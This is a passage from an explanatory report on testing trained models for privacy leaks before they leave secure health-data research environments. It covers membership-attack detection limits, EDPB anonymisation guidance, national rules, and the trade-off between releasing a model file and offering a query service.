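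Besides the likelihood-ratio attack and the attribute attack, the toolkit includes what Smith and colleagues call a worst-case membership attack. It trains a second model, a random forest by default, to tell the target's outputs for training records from its outputs for test records. This gives the simulated attacker an advantage over a real outsider, who would not know which records were which. The advantage is meant to allow for stronger attacks that researchers may invent after the release. However, the attack learns one rule for everybody, so it could still miss someone like Ben, the unusual young patient in the earlier example, whose prediction looks suspicious only when compared with the predictions of models trained without him.

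The attacks need people who were not in the training data but resemble those who were. If the two groups differ, an attack may succeed by detecting that difference, which reveals nothing about the model. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, from the Swedish institute RISE, cites a study of eight published test collections for large models in which an attack that did not use the model beat the attacks under evaluation. An environment can avoid this problem by setting aside a random part of the data before the researcher starts work. The UK project GRAIMATTER recommends that the staff keep this part and never give it to the research team.

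### What a failed attack proves

A simulated attack may fail because the model leaks little, or because the test is too weak to detect the leak. A test's detection limit is the smallest leak it would reliably find. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, the RISE researchers work through an example in which a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand is used on a model trained on data from 1,000 people.

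If the model leaks nothing, the test will flag one of the 1,000 people on average. It will flag at least three people in 8.0% of tests and at least four in 1.9%. A checker who wants a false alarm in fewer than 5% of tests can therefore count only four or more flags as evidence of a leak. The table shows how often the checker would see at least four flags if the attack always flagged a person whose record the model exposes.

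| People whose records the model exposes | Chance of four or more flags |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 100% |

If the model exposes only one or two people, the test will probably find nothing unusual. Real attacks also miss some of the people at risk. If the attack flags an exposed person only half the time, the model has to expose 12 people before the test has a 95% chance of detecting the problem. If the attack flags one exposed person in ten, the model has to expose 67.

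A reassuring result gives the checker only an upper limit on how many people are exposed. If the test flags one person, the checker can be 95% confident that the attack exposes no more than about 0.4% of the 1,000 people, or three or four patients. That limit covers only this attack, and it again assumes that the attack catches everyone at risk. With 100,000 training records, the test can detect a much smaller share of exposed people, about 0.04%, but that is still 36 people.

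The example also assumes that the checker knows the attack's false positive rate exactly, but in practice the checker estimates it by running the attack on people outside the training data. If the attack flags one of 1,000 such people, it has to flag at least seven training records before the difference is significant.

The quality of the attack matters as much as the number of records. In one of the RISE researchers' own experiments, the likelihood-ratio attack found 12.9% of training images at a false positive rate of 1% when it used 64 comparison models. With eight, one version of the attack found 2.7%. Averages can also hide the risk to individual records. Aerni and colleagues, whom the RISE researchers cite, describe a case in which an attack identified 4% of training records at a false positive rate of 0.1% but identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time.

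A checker can test what an attack is able to detect by planting artificial records in the training data, designed to be as easy to expose as possible. Auditors call these records canaries. If the attack cannot find the canaries, its failure to find real patients is little evidence that they are safe. If it finds most of the canaries, the checker learns how sensitive the attack is to that kind of record. The method assumes that the real patients at risk resemble the canaries. The canaries also stay in the model if the environment releases the version it tested.

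The RISE researchers compare this with laboratories that test food or drinking water, which must show what their methods can detect before anyone relies on the results. They propose that a report on a model give the test's detection limit, its uncertainty and the results for the most vulnerable records. A checker could then compare the upper limit of the estimated risk, rather than the estimate itself, with the environment's threshold. This would block some harmless models from small studies, where the uncertainty is large. The environment would also need a threshold, and no threshold is generally accepted.

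### What European data protection law asks for

In the European Union, the legal question is whether a model is anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous information. In July 2024 the data protection authority in Hamburg argued that large language models do not store personal data. Five months later the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the national authorities, took a different view of trained models in general. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), authorities have to judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Some models are never anonymous, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice.

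The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that anyone could extract training data about a person directly from it, or obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. This must hold for every person in the training data, so an average attack result is not enough. The assessment must also consider all the means that somebody is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB does not say what probability counts as insignificant.

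The opinion lists evidence that an authority may ask for, including steps to limit the personal data in training, measures against overfitting, differential privacy, and the results of simulated attacks. It also mentions the ratio of training data to parameters, which is similar to the degrees-of-freedom rule, but sets no minimum. None of these items is conclusive alone. The EDPB notes that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only about those attacks. An organisation that cannot document effective measures may breach the regulation's accountability duty, so a checker has a legal reason to keep the test reports as well as the decision.

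In July 2026 the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover anonymous data in general. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*, so the final text may differ. Under the draft's three criteria, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link the data to other data about the same person, or draw certain inferences about a person. If data meet all three, the holder can treat them as anonymous. Otherwise the holder has to investigate further, and may still conclude that they are anonymous.

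The criterion on inference matters most for models. An inference breaks it only if it is specific and meaningful. A specific inference concerns one identifiable person. A meaningful one could affect that person's rights or interests, depends on the released data, and could not come from general knowledge or data about the population. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that uses past loans to predict that a new applicant will probably not repay. The applicant was not in the loan data, so the inference does not break the criterion. For someone who was in the data, the holder can make the comparison described earlier, with and without that person's records.

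The draft also covers leaks that a minimum count misses. In its example of differencing, a company reports that it pays its six engineers €550,000 a year in total, while an internal report shows that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone with both figures can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000, although each total covers at least five people. In its example of class disclosure, all the members of a team answer a survey and none gives a score above 3, so their manager learns that they are all critical.

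An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, but the attacker has to know when it has worked. The EDPB describes an attacker who infers the salaries of all the employees in an organisation, gets one right, and cannot tell which one. That attack does not count as successful. This is a reason to report how many members of the training data an attack finds at a very low false positive rate, because an attacker could be confident about those people.

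Whether data are anonymous can also depend on who holds them. A holder may assess each recipient separately, considering what that recipient knows and could find out, or may assume that every recipient is as capable as the most capable one. Separate assessment suits a model given to one hospital under contract, provided the hospital cannot pass it on. A model on a public website can reach anyone, including relatives and employers of the people in the training data.

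### Rules for research environments

These documents do not explain how staff in a secure research environment should test a model. The environments themselves and the rules for health data set more specific requirements. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* includes several examples.

Findata, the Finnish authority that approves the reuse of health and social data, asks anyone who wants to export a model to complete a 28-question form covering the model, its training data, its performance, its intended use, any privacy techniques, and any tests against attacks. Findata then assesses the risk itself. A form takes little effort and can quickly show, for example, that somebody wants to export a support-vector machine. But answers about how a researcher built a model do not measure what the model leaks, and the applicant has an interest in the outcome.

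The EU adopted the European Health Data Space regulation in February 2025 to open health records to research across its member states. Under the regulation, researchers can access the records only inside a secure processing environment, and national health data bodies must review every download to ensure that only non-personal data leaves. This review also covers model files, so these bodies will have to decide which models are anonymous.

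The Swedish data protection authority examined a plan by two healthcare providers to train a model together without exchanging patient records. In 2023 it concluded that it could not rule out that each provider would gain access to personal data held by the other, because either could use its own records to start a membership attack on the joint model. It limited this conclusion to the conditions of that project.

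In the United Kingdom, the GRAIMATTER project recommended in 2022 that staff of research environments check every model before release, not only the risky types, because in its experiments many settings that looked safe on one dataset were highly unsafe on another. It recommends running simulated membership and attribute attacks, not relying on averages alone, and not releasing models that contain their training records. It also suggests a crude but useful check that the model file is many times smaller than the training data. A table of 10,000 patients with 20 numbers each takes up about 1.6 megabytes, and a forest of 100 fully grown trees can easily be larger than that.

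GRAIMATTER's finding and Preen and Smith's can both be true, because the ranking of settings by risk can stay similar between datasets while the overall level of risk changes. A forest with the same settings might expose nobody in a register of 100,000 people and several people in a trial of 200.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, uses a different standard for anonymous data in general. It asks organisations to consider whether a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with access to public resources, could identify people in the data. This standard is sensible for a table or an anonymised file, but published attack software has made it harder to apply to models. A competent person with no training in machine learning may now be able to download and run an attack that only specialists could carry out a few years ago.

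### A file that nobody can recall

An environment can release the model file, or keep the model on its server and let outsiders query it. The choice affects what an attacker can see and what the environment can do later.

| | Model file | Query service |
|---|---|---|
| What a recipient gets | The whole model, to copy and examine without limit | Answers to queries |
| Who can use it | Anyone, once somebody has published it | People whom the provider admits |
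| Attacks to test before release | Membership and attribute inference, plus reconstruction from weights, counts and random seeds | Membership and attribute inference, plus copying of the model |
| If somebody invents a stronger attack | Existing copies remain exposed | The provider can restrict, retrain or close the service |
| If a patient asks for deletion | The provider cannot reach the copies | The provider can retrain without the patient |

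Similar membership tests suit a model released as a file and one offered as a query service, because the best-established membership attacks use only a model's answers. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of privacy for a file than for a service. Someone with the file may also be able to reconstruct records from a random forest's leaf counts or recover images from a neural network's weights, and a membership test does not check for either.

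A provider can keep a safety margin by testing a file against an attacker who knows more than any real one is likely to, for example all the training records except one. This protects against attackers who have better information, but perhaps not against those who have a better method. Differential privacy also covers methods not yet invented, because its guarantee does not depend on how the attacker works. It reduces accuracy, but that loss is easier to justify for a file that the environment can never withdraw.

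After a model is released, its publisher can do little about a deletion request. Suppose a hospital publishes a model and deletes the training data, and a patient withdraws consent a year later. The hospital can no longer compare models trained with and without that patient, and the earlier test averaged over thousands of people, so it is almost useless for judging the risk to one of them. Retraining may not solve the problem even if the data still exist. When Carlini and colleagues removed the 10% of records that were easiest to attack and trained new models on the rest, some records that had been safe became exposed. This can happen because less extreme outliers stand out more once the most extreme ones are gone.

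In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that outsiders had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train imitations of them. This shows why the provider of a query service has to check its users. A hospital that admits only clinicians with verified identities is much better able to prevent such copying than a company that sells access to the public. If someone copies the hospital's model, the copy may keep some of the original's dependence on individual patients.

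Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by making the training data anonymous before they build the model. A model cannot contain more information about people than the data behind it, so this works if the data would also be anonymous to whoever receives the model. It fails if the data are anonymous only because the people inside the secure environment don't know enough to identify anyone. An analyst in a secure room may be unable to identify anyone in a file of exact ages and admission dates, while a patient's neighbour could easily recognise that patient. If a model trained on that file goes on a public website, the neighbour can get the model too.

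An environment that is unsure about a model can start with a query service and publish the file later, once researchers have had time to attack similar models. It cannot limit users to queries after publishing the file.
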